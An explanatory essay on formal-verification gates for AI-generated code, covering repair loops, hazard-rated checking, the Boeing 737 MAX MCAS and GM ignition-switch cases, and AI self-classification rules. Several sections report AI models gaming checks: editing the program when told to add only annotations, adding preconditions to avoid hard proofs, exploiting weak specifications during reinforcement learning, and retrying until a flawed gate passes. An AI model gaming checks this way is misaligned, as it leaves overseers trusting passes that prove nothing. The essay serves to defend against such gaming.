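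EVIDENT is slow, taking about ten minutes per warning, and costs about 50 cents each time. It also doesn't make a gate sound, because its checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that the harness includes every dangerous run. The test had only 40 bugs, so the true rate at which EVIDENT dismisses bugs could still be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues also assume that the model is trying to do its task, which an operator who distrusts the model can't rely on.

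Loop invariants avoid this weakness because the verifier can check them against the original program. The model might propose 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 8 for the loop over the eight readings. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes a system in which a solver checks that a proposed invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result. If any check fails, the model tries again. The system solved all 133 problems in the Code2Inv benchmark, where an earlier machine-learning method had solved 92.

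Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, applied the same principle to 866 harder test problems from a verification competition. Their system discards any invariant that doesn't help prove the required property.

Models can also supply the contracts that let a verifier examine one function at a time. A frame condition is the part of a contract that lists which memory a function may change. Without one, the verifier may have to assume that a call has changed everything, and it then raises false alarms. *AutoFraming* (2026) reports that its system wrote frame conditions without errors for 78 of 84 real C functions, compared with 28 for an earlier tool.

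Full specifications are harder. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined 354 functions that failed in VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage memory directly, and found 1,652 errors in the models' annotations. About 23% were syntax or type errors, and another 71% were practical errors, which mostly left VeriFast without enough information to complete the proof. A gate would refuse all 354 functions, including any that were safe, until someone repaired the annotations.

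## Rejection messages and automatic repair

When a gate rejects an output, the AI generator can often use the gate's message to revise the output itself and resubmit it. This repair loop passes the earlier test for lowering friction because the gate still accepts the same set of outputs. But the loop gives the generator many more attempts, which is dangerous if the specification has a gap that lets bad outputs pass.

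### What a useful rejection contains

Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, returns a diagnostic for each failed check. According to *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a diagnostic contains the kind of failure, its location in the source code and the expression that failed. A summary line then counts the proof obligations that Verus proved and the errors it found.

This helps an author find the failed obligation, but not necessarily why it failed. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) lists four possible causes: the claim is false, an invariant is too weak, the proof lacks a fact, or the solver has too much surrounding information to process. Each needs a different repair. An author who rewrites correct code because the proof lacked a fact wastes an attempt and may add a bug.

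A concrete counterexample can narrow down the cause. For the earlier function that reads the array at a position the caller supplies, the counterexample *i* = 8 shows that the code is wrong, because a caller can supply 8.

Suppose a loop over the eight readings keeps two counts. On each pass it reads position 8 − *k*, then raises *i* by one and lowers *k* by one, starting from *i* = 0 and *k* = 8 and stopping when *i* reaches 8. This code is correct because *i* + *k* is always 8. But if the author's invariant is only 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 8, the solver can return the counterexample *i* = 3, *k* = 20, which would read position −12 but which no real run reaches. The author should add *i* + *k* = 8 to the invariant and leave the code unchanged.

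A good rejection message makes clear whether the verifier has shown the output to be wrong or has only failed to prove it right, so the author knows whether to fix the code or the proof.

Wesselink and colleagues look for this difference by running a Python copy of the program on random inputs. If a proposed invariant fails in a real run, it is false and no proof exists. Their tool also takes a state from a real run, alters it so that the invariant still holds, and runs the loop body once. If the invariant then fails, it is too weak. They used the tool on seven obligations where every technique for helping the solver had failed, and all seven claims were false.

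### Why solver counterexamples are hard to read

Verus translates a program into logical conditions and passes them to the solver Z3. The translation drops much of the type information and adds variables that have no counterpart in the source code. Many of the conditions concern every element of an array or every possible number. Z3 can't always decide whether these conditions hold, so it often returns "unknown".

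In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a short function that finds the largest number in an array. When one of its invariants failed, the query to Z3 was 7,083 lines long, and Z3 returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. Reading the log by hand, they recovered an array of 1,681 numbers, most of them unspecified, with the loop at position 537. They report that Verus's developers have dropped support for counterexamples because the values were misleading.

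The ExVerus system has a language model write a new, much smaller query in terms of the program's own variables. The query includes only the failed claim and the annotations relevant to it, and the model can give details such as the array's length fixed values to make the query easier to solve. For the same function, this produced an array of two numbers, both −1, with the loop at position 1 and a recorded maximum of 0. The problem is easy to see because 0 isn't in the array.

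The model may write the query incorrectly, so ExVerus tests its counterexamples to loop invariants. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to the counterexample's values, and checks the invariant before and after the body. If Verus reported that the loop body doesn't preserve the invariant, a genuine counterexample will pass the first check and fail the second. ExVerus doesn't test counterexamples for other kinds of error. A wrong counterexample only wastes an attempt, because Verus still checks the finished proof.

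The model then judges whether a real run could reach the state in the counterexample. If so, the model replaces the invariant. If not, it strengthens the invariant. ExVerus generates several candidate repairs, tests them against counterexamples, and keeps the one that rules out the most.

Yang and colleagues compared ExVerus with a simpler loop that returned only Verus's error messages. They also tried a version that gave the model counterexamples but left out the testing and the specialised repairs. The table converts their percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 into numbers of completed proofs.

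| Benchmark | Tasks | Error messages only | Untested counterexamples | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 122 | 124 | 129 |
| DafnyBench, translated to Verus | 67 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| LeetCode problems | 28 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| HumanEval problems | 68 | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 309 | 213 | 214 | 229 |

Untested counterexamples barely helped this model. The gain came from testing the counterexamples and using them to choose between repairs, and half of that gain came from a single benchmark. A weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gained more on VerusBench, where its success rate rose from 60% with error messages to 72% with the full system.

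ExVerus averaged 12 minutes and $0.04 per task with DeepSeek-V3.1, and about four minutes and $0.42 with GPT-4o. Both times are longer than the 1.8 minutes that the user in the earlier cost model would wait.

### The loop as an algorithm

ExVerus and most similar systems follow the same steps:

1. The generator proposes an output.
2. The gate checks it against the specification.
3. If the gate accepts the output, the loop ends and the output takes effect.
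4. If the generator has used all its attempts, the loop ends in a refusal.
5. Otherwise the gate returns its message, the generator revises the output, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns refusals to the agent, though its check is a classifier rather than a proof.

The idea predates language models that can program. In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues described a method, now known as counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a programmer leaves a gap in a program and a solver fills it. Suppose a function visits the eight readings in reverse order by reading position *h* − *i* as *i* runs from 0 to 7, and the solver must find *h*. It tries *h* = 0, and the checker returns the counterexample *i* = 3, which would read position −3. Only values of *h* from 3 to 10 work when *i* is 3, so the solver tries 3. The checker returns *i* = 7, which leaves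 only values of *h* from 7 to 10. The solver tries 7, and the checker proves that every read is in range.

The solver permanently excludes every candidate that fails on a counterexample, so if there are finitely many candidates, it must eventually find a correct one or establish that none exists. This isn't guaranteed with a language model, which receives the counterexample as text and may repeat an old mistake or undo an earlier repair. ExVerus partly addresses this by ranking repairs by the counterexamples they exclude.

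In the cost model, a repair loop reduces the rework *r* and the loss *L* from correct rejections, as auto mode's returned refusals do. It also reduces the false rejection rate *q* when a correct program only needed a better invariant, but it lengthens the wait *w*.

### Choosing what to repair next

A verifier often reports several errors at once, and fixing one can remove or create others. AutoVerus and VeruSAGE, two repair systems for Verus, use a fixed priority list to choose which error to fix next. Jiang and colleagues describe a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, for which Verus reported that the addition might overflow and that an invariant might fail. The fixed list put the overflow first, and five rounds of repair made no measurable progress. When repair started with the invariant instead, Verus accepted the program within five rounds, because the relation the invariant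 expressed was useful for both proofs.

To find out how often the order matters, the researchers recorded the results of trying different orders from each of 3,224 starting programs. Only 718 of these offered a choice of error type along the default path. Another order did better than the default in 230 of those 718, including just 39 where it produced an accepted program and the default did not.

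Jiang and colleagues then trained a model, VeruSteer, to choose which error to repair next, based on the program, the diagnostics and the earlier repairs. Over 1,270 test cases, it raised the number of accepted programs from 185 to 194, gaining twelve and losing three. Even perfect choices among the recorded repairs would have produced only 200 accepted programs, so most failures came from the repairs themselves rather than their order. These figures come from replaying stored repairs, and a live system might do better or worse.

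*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts each Dafny error into one of four categories and sends it to a matching repair step. A missing invariant, for example, goes to a step that writes invariants. With the language model GPT-5.5, SkillForge produced accepted programs for 163 of 178 tasks (91.6%), compared with 73.6% for a loop that returned the error and asked the model to fix it. SkillForge took an average of 14 seconds per task, which the user in the cost model would tolerate.

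Liu and colleagues assembled the benchmark and adapted the rival methods themselves, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also give the average number of attempts per success as 1.8, while their own counts imply about 1.4. Those counts show how quickly the returns from further attempts fall:

| Attempt | Programs still unverified | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 127 | 71% |
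| 2 | 51 | 21 | 41% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 12% |

The programs left after three attempts are mostly ones the model can't repair. A low limit on attempts therefore sacrifices few correct programs.

### Progress since 2025

The 44% success rate in Verus from the 2025 vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is now out of date. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks in each of four programming languages. Given specifications prepared by people, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code that Verus accepted for 98 of the Rust tasks without any repair. With a repair loop and some extra guidance, it reached 100 in Rust, Java and Python, and 91 in C. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, and easier problems may account for part of the rise.

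Some of the progress in Lean also comes from organising the search better. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, split each proof into smaller goals and repaired them separately. This raised the success rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46% to 69% without changing the underlying model. On a larger benchmark, the method solved only 7 of 42 tasks that the system had previously failed to solve.

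AI models can now verify much harder programs when a person supervises them. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny, with more than 74,000 lines of code and proof. The hardest was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two points. To their knowledge, nobody had produced a machine-checked proof of it before. This one took 14 days from the first written algorithm to the first successful check. Nineteen of the 37 algorithms took one day each, and one took 123 days, partly because work stalled until the team had better proof techniques.

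The model looked for proofs, while the human supervisors approved what each algorithm had to achieve and stepped in when a strategy was failing.

### Changing the task to get a pass

The repair loop rewards any output the gate accepts, even if the gate's operator would not want it. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) studied tasks in which a model receives a finished program and may add only annotations, such as invariants. Models sometimes changed the program instead. In one example, the original code set *b* to *a* + 1 before a loop and the model set it to *a*, so any resulting proof would have been about a different program.

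DafnyPro checks whether the model has changed the program itself while adding annotations. It strips the annotations from the model's version with Dafny's own parser and compares the rest with the original. If they differ in any way, it rejects the attempt before running the verifier. With this check, a small set of general proof hints and up to ten attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. Banerjee and colleagues say that some earlier results were too high because less careful checks had missed changes to the program.

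In the published pseudocode, an attempt that fails the comparison doesn't count towards the limit of ten, so a model that keeps editing the program could continue indefinitely. An operator who wants a firm limit should count these attempts too.

When the generator is writing the program from scratch, it has to be free to change the code, so the operator needs to protect the specification instead. SkillForge's approach is risky for a gate because, if it flags a gap in the specification, it can add conditions, including preconditions that restrict the inputs. Adding *x* ≥ 0 is reasonable if the user asked for a function on non-negative numbers, but a generator could also avoid a difficult proof by excluding the inputs on which its program fails.

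If the array function takes input from outside the program, adding the precondition 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 7 would make the gate accept the unsafe version, but an input of 8 would still cause an out-of-bounds read. Liu and colleagues compared SkillForge's 163 accepted programs with reference versions and found that nine weren't equivalent.

### When training rewards the loophole

A developer can also use the verifier's verdicts to train a model through reinforcement learning. The model writes many candidate programs, the verifier scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. Tan trained open-source models this way on Dafny tasks, and the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

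Tan found that much of this progress came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After he removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the models make several attempts with feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and training methods differ, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the original gain was false. It does suggest caution about any rising pass rate when nobody has examined the specifications.

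Loopholes are a more serious problem in training than in a single repair loop, where they affect one output, because a model that has learned to look for loopholes may use them in every task.

### Verified programs with little to prove

A model can also pass a gate without deliberately exploiting it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a method by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it to Python. The study used Claude Opus 4.7 to make ten attempts at each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results.

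They then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition that mentioned a condition or function defined in its specification. Only 1.9% did. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that mentioned neither, and 94.7% had no postcondition, so Dafny had no general statement of the correct result to prove for them. On two other benchmarks, 2.3% and 2.7% of the accepted programs passed this check.

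Vempaty and colleagues stress that the test behind the 1.9% figure checks only for a name. It rejects a meaningful postcondition written out in full, such as "the result is twice *x*", and accepts a named condition that is always true. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of proofs that were empty.

They also used only one model, and the method's example prompt listed expected results for particular inputs instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes these results during verification and checks them when the program runs. The model may have copied the example. The code was mostly good, since 92.6% of attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests.

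Even without a postcondition, Dafny checks that a program terminates and that its array reads stay in range. That may be enough if the gate's specification is only that a program must never read outside the array, but it establishes very little if the operator needs the program to give the right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which refuses any program whose postconditions don't mention the specification. Among its fully verified Rust programs, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faults in the translation from Dafny or in the tests.

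An example from their paper shows how a weak specification can pass the naming test. A function is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification defines a condition called "MaxCorrect" that requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 meets this condition, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Qian and colleagues measured how such gaps affect repair. They had each model write its own specification, froze it, and let the model repair only the code and proof hints. A solver then checked whether the frozen specification covered a separate list of requirements that people had prepared for each task. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C tasks, repair raised the number of accepted programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11.

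Better specifications helped, but they made the proofs harder. When Qian and colleagues had the model Kimi-K2.7-Code list the requirements before writing specifications for the Rust tasks, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, while accepted programs fell from 91 to 60. More rejections after an operator improves a specification therefore don't necessarily mean that the verifier has become worse. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model they tested, produced accepted code with a complete specification for only 65.5% of tasks when it had to write both.

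### How retries add up

Suppose a flawed specification gives each bad attempt an independent 1% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of *n* bad attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a gate has a 1% chance of accepting a bad output on each independent attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 5% after five attempts, 18% after twenty and 63% after a hundred. A gate that looks 99% reliable for a single submission can therefore be quite weak against a generator that keeps retrying. If the gate is sound and the specification has no gap, the chance is zero on every attempt and retries do no harm.

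The risk is greatest on tasks the generator rarely gets right. If half of its attempts are good, about 1% of the accepted outputs will be bad. If only 1% of its attempts are good, about half of the accepted outputs will be bad. An average over mostly easy tasks would hide this.

Real attempts aren't independent. A generator that submits nearly the same program each time may never find the gap, in which case the formula overstates the risk. A generator that learns from each rejection message may find it much sooner. Detailed counterexamples help a generator repair its work, but they also help a dishonest one find what the gate fails to check.

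### Keeping the loop honest

The operator's first protection is to lock the specification before the loop starts. Wesselink and colleagues have a person approve each algorithm's contract, and their tools then lock it. The lock covers every definition the contract uses, because an agent could otherwise leave a term such as "MaxCorrect" in the contract and change its definition elsewhere. Other checks stop the agent from altering the generated code or adding unproved assumptions. A person must explicitly approve any change to a locked contract.

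This takes human time, and good specifications are scarce. Locking a specification also preserves its gaps, as Qian and colleagues demonstrated.

Limiting attempts leaves fewer chances to exploit those gaps. In SkillForge's results, stopping after three attempts would have lost only five of the 163 accepted programs. The limit has to apply to the task, not to each agent or session. If fifty agents each make five attempts at the same task, the formula for independent bad attempts gives a 92% chance that at least one gets through.

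The operator should also test the specification separately from the code. Wesselink and colleagues run each algorithm on random inputs and check its contract against the results before they attempt a proof. These tests can expose a contract that is wrong or too strict, but if the program is correct, they will pass even when the contract is too weak.

To find weak specifications, the operator also needs examples of wrong outputs. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a program and checks that the program accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. It would catch the weak specification "MaxCorrect", which accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7. Vempaty and colleagues applied four checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 programs that had already passed both Dafny and the hidden tests, and only 41% passed all four.

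These tests lose much of their value if their results go back to the generator, because the loop will then search for outputs that pass them too. It is safer to run hidden tests after the gate accepts an output and to send any failure to a person as a sign of a possible gap in the specification. If the tests catch nine out of ten bad outputs, the 18% chance after twenty attempts falls to about 1.8%.

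## Matching strictness to hazard, and hazards rated too low

An operator can also save time by checking each output only as strictly as its potential for harm requires. A script that formats the temperature report can do little damage, so it needs less evidence than one that controls the heater. Aviation has worked this way for decades. But the gate then depends on the hazard ratings, and the people who have to wait for the strictest checks have a reason to want low ratings.

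### Assurance levels in aviation

Aircraft designers begin by identifying the ways a system can fail, called failure conditions, and describing how each would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Under ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, the severity of these conditions determines the system's development assurance level. DO-178C, the matching standard for software, sets the objectives a developer must meet at each level.

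| Failure condition | Typical effect | Level | DO-178C objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Each condition's own effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | Reduced safety margin, much more work for the crew | C | 62 | Every statement |
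| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | D | 26 | No set share of the code |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program moves a control surface if the aircraft's nose is too high and its flaps are up. Level C requires tests to run every statement, which a single test does if both conditions hold. Level B needs a second test in which the program doesn't move the surface. Level A needs at least three, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The higher levels also require someone other than the developer to verify more of the work. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some objectives with formal proofs instead of tests.

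The rating also limits how often a failure may occur. The usual limits per flight hour are one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. No single fault may cause a catastrophe on its own.

Carmakers use a similar scale from A to D under the standard ISO 26262, but they combine three ratings: how severe the harm could be, how often drivers face a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could avoid it. A potentially fatal failure in everyday driving gets level D if few drivers could avoid the harm, but only level B if nearly all could. Overestimating how many drivers could avoid the harm can therefore lower the required assurance by two levels.

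### What tiering saves

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, most of them harmless.

| Illustrative tier | Actions | Time per check | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 0.1 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Middle | 90 | 10 seconds | 900 seconds |
| High | 10 | 600 seconds | 6,000 seconds |
| All | 1,000 | 7 seconds on average | 6,990 seconds |

The checks take just under two hours in total, but they would take almost seven days if every action had the strictest check. Claude Code's auto mode gets part of its speed from tiers like these.

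Matching strictness to hazard preserves the gate's guarantee if every tier has a sound check against the full specification. But lower tiers usually enforce fewer rules or accept weaker evidence, such as tests instead of a proof. The guarantee then depends on correct hazard ratings as well as a correct world model. If someone rates a dangerous action too low, the gate may accept a violation that the strictest check would have caught, which weakens the guarantee even though nobody has changed a rule.

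Almost all the remaining delay comes from the ten high-tier actions. Moving one of them to the middle tier saves 590 seconds. Moving all ten cuts the average check from 7 seconds to 1.1 seconds, which could look like an engineering improvement.

Ten minutes is also far longer than the 1.8 minutes the user in the earlier cost model would wait before bypassing the gate. Rating the hazard too low may be even more attractive than bypassing, because the log will record that the action passed the check its tier required. The user then expects a smaller penalty, so *d* is low.

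### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the air, but a high reading from only one could activate MCAS.

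On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing reasoned that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, correct it with their ordinary controls, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued.

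The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), asked an international panel to review its certification of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains how much depended on the pilots' speed. Boeing assumed that they would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

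0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. It also came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. Yet in its guidance, the FAA asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the standard assumption without evidence.

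Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real failure. The NTSB found that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the accident flights, the same sensor fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, along with the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

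The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash survived the same fault, but they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed either. Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, found in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the captain switched off the automatic stabiliser control only after three unintended movements. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, had warned him that the aircraft was diving. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches, so the airline's engineers didn't learn two of the most important facts about the failure.

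### What Boeing didn't reassess

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let the system move the stabiliser more than four times as far, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on a review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. AirInsight, quoting KNKT's conclusions, gives the new maximum as 2.5 degrees.

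This made the pilots' response much more important. Under the old limit of about 0.6 degrees, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second and would stop by itself after a little over two seconds, before a pilot was supposed to react. Under the new limit, it could keep moving the stabiliser for more than nine seconds. Boeing's figure of 1.08 degrees now depended on the pilot responding promptly, and the stabiliser could move more than twice as far if the pilot was slow.

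Boeing reconsidered the rating. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised system in a motion simulator and that Boeing left the rating unchanged. But Boeing didn't update the written safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment covered the requirements only through Revision C, which was limited to high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

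Boeing said that high speed was the critical case, so extending the system to low speeds didn't require a new assessment. There is some logic to that, since the same stabiliser movement has more effect at high speed. But the revised system could move the stabiliser much further, and at low speeds it could activate during an ordinary climb after take-off.

Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. But if the crew corrects only part of each movement, the errors add up. For example, a pilot who undoes 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time will be 2.5 degrees out of balance after five activations. On the Lion Air flight, the crew no longer fully countered the final few activations.

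Another omission arose because Boeing's list recorded only the worst case. Its analysis of combined failures covered the loss of one angle sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing already considered this catastrophic, so it didn't revise the analysis when it introduced MCAS. But with MCAS, a false reading from a single sensor could move the stabiliser, which made this more likely failure far more dangerous.

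The FAA was poorly placed to notice the low-speed expansion, because Boeing's certification plans didn't describe it and Boeing's account of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The inspector general found that Boeing hadn't pointed the revisions out to the FAA's certification engineers, according to Insurance Journal. The FAA initially kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated them to a unit within Boeing that acted on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers.

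### What a higher rating would have required

KNKT concluded that the "major" rating meant Boeing didn't have to analyse the failure more rigorously. A "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating would have called for two more analyses. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out the effects of each part failing. In a fault tree analysis, they start with the dangerous event and work back to every combination of faults that could cause it.

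A fault tree for unintended MCAS activation would soon reach the angle sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. With one sensor, MCAS activates wrongly at the same rate, which just meets the usual limit for a major failure but is 100 times too often for a hazardous one. If MCAS required two sensors to agree and their faults were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which would meet even the limit for a catastrophic failure.

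The analysis might not have been enough by itself. Boeing did use a "hazardous" rating for MCAS in a rarer part of the aircraft's flight range. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that it met the limit partly by counting the small chance of being there. If an aircraft spends one thousandth of its time in such conditions, a failure rate of one in 10,000 is enough to give

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000.

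The panel said the FAA guidance behind the 1/1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Another generous assumption can therefore weaken the strict requirements that follow a high hazard rating.

Still, a higher rating would have made the single sensor much harder to defend, and the panel believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. FAA (2022) later reviewed the aircraft and identified three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors, activates only once per high-angle event and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it.

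### Error, pressure and concealment

Much of the official evidence points to error. Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. KNKT didn't attribute the Lion Air accident to the design alone, but listed nine contributing factors, as Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

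The same evidence shows pressure to keep requirements low. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was trying to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and that the committee's five themes included production pressure and a "culture of concealment". The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

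Boeing also had evidence against the four-second assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises an investigation by the committee's Democratic majority staff, who found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the FAA.

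The clearest evidence of intent to deceive concerns pilot training, not the hazard rating. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, the following year. Neither the settlement nor the acquittal establishes that anyone rated the hazard "major" while believing that rating to be wrong. It is easier to show that Boeing had reasons to doubt the rating and little incentive to investigate them.

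Boeing said it was committed to working with the FAA on the Joint Authorities Technical Review's recommendations (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations, but the inspector general's page still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for certifying changed aircraft. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

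### A safety defect that General Motors called inconvenient

General Motors (GM) made a similar mistake with much simpler technology. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. Valukas (2014), in a report to GM's board on the ignition switch recalls, describes how engineers treated the problem as a customer convenience issue because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car.

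GM had overlooked that the switch also turned off the airbags, so a driver who lost power and then crashed might have no airbag. Labeling the problem a matter of convenience made this harder to discover, because it removed the urgency of a safety problem. It also let GM decide the matter on cost. In 2005 GM closed an inquiry into the switch without a fix because none of the proposed solutions had an acceptable business case.

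GM began recalling the cars only in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Valukas found a long pattern of failures by individuals and committees, but no company-wide conspiracy to hide the defect. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, accepted the findings and dismissed 15 employees. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from its regulator. The early low rating was a separate failing from the later concealment, but it gave the concealment more time to develop.

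### When AI providers and users rate themselves

The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Article 6(3) exempts a system used in these areas if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

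The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to a regulator on request. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, left self-assessment in place. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, so *d* isn't zero, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

The exemption also depends on how people use the system. Suppose a provider sells software that ranks job applications, and the provider says that a recruiter makes every decision. If the recruiter has 800 applications and reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected 780 people. The low rating assumes that the recruiter reviews every application, which the provider may never have measured. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots.

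New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it is to check such judgements from outside. The law requires employers to have an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers decide whether theirs does. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires.

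The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. For the same reason, a regulator can't use the number of published audits to measure how often employers rate themselves too leniently.

### Rating by consequence

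An operator can rate an action by the harm it could cause if the expected human response never came. On that basis, unintended activation of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX would have been rated catastrophic from the start. The operator would rate an AI agent's command by the systems it can reach, such as a production database, rather than by the agent's stated intent. A program can often identify those systems from the agent's permissions, so the agent doesn't rate its own output.

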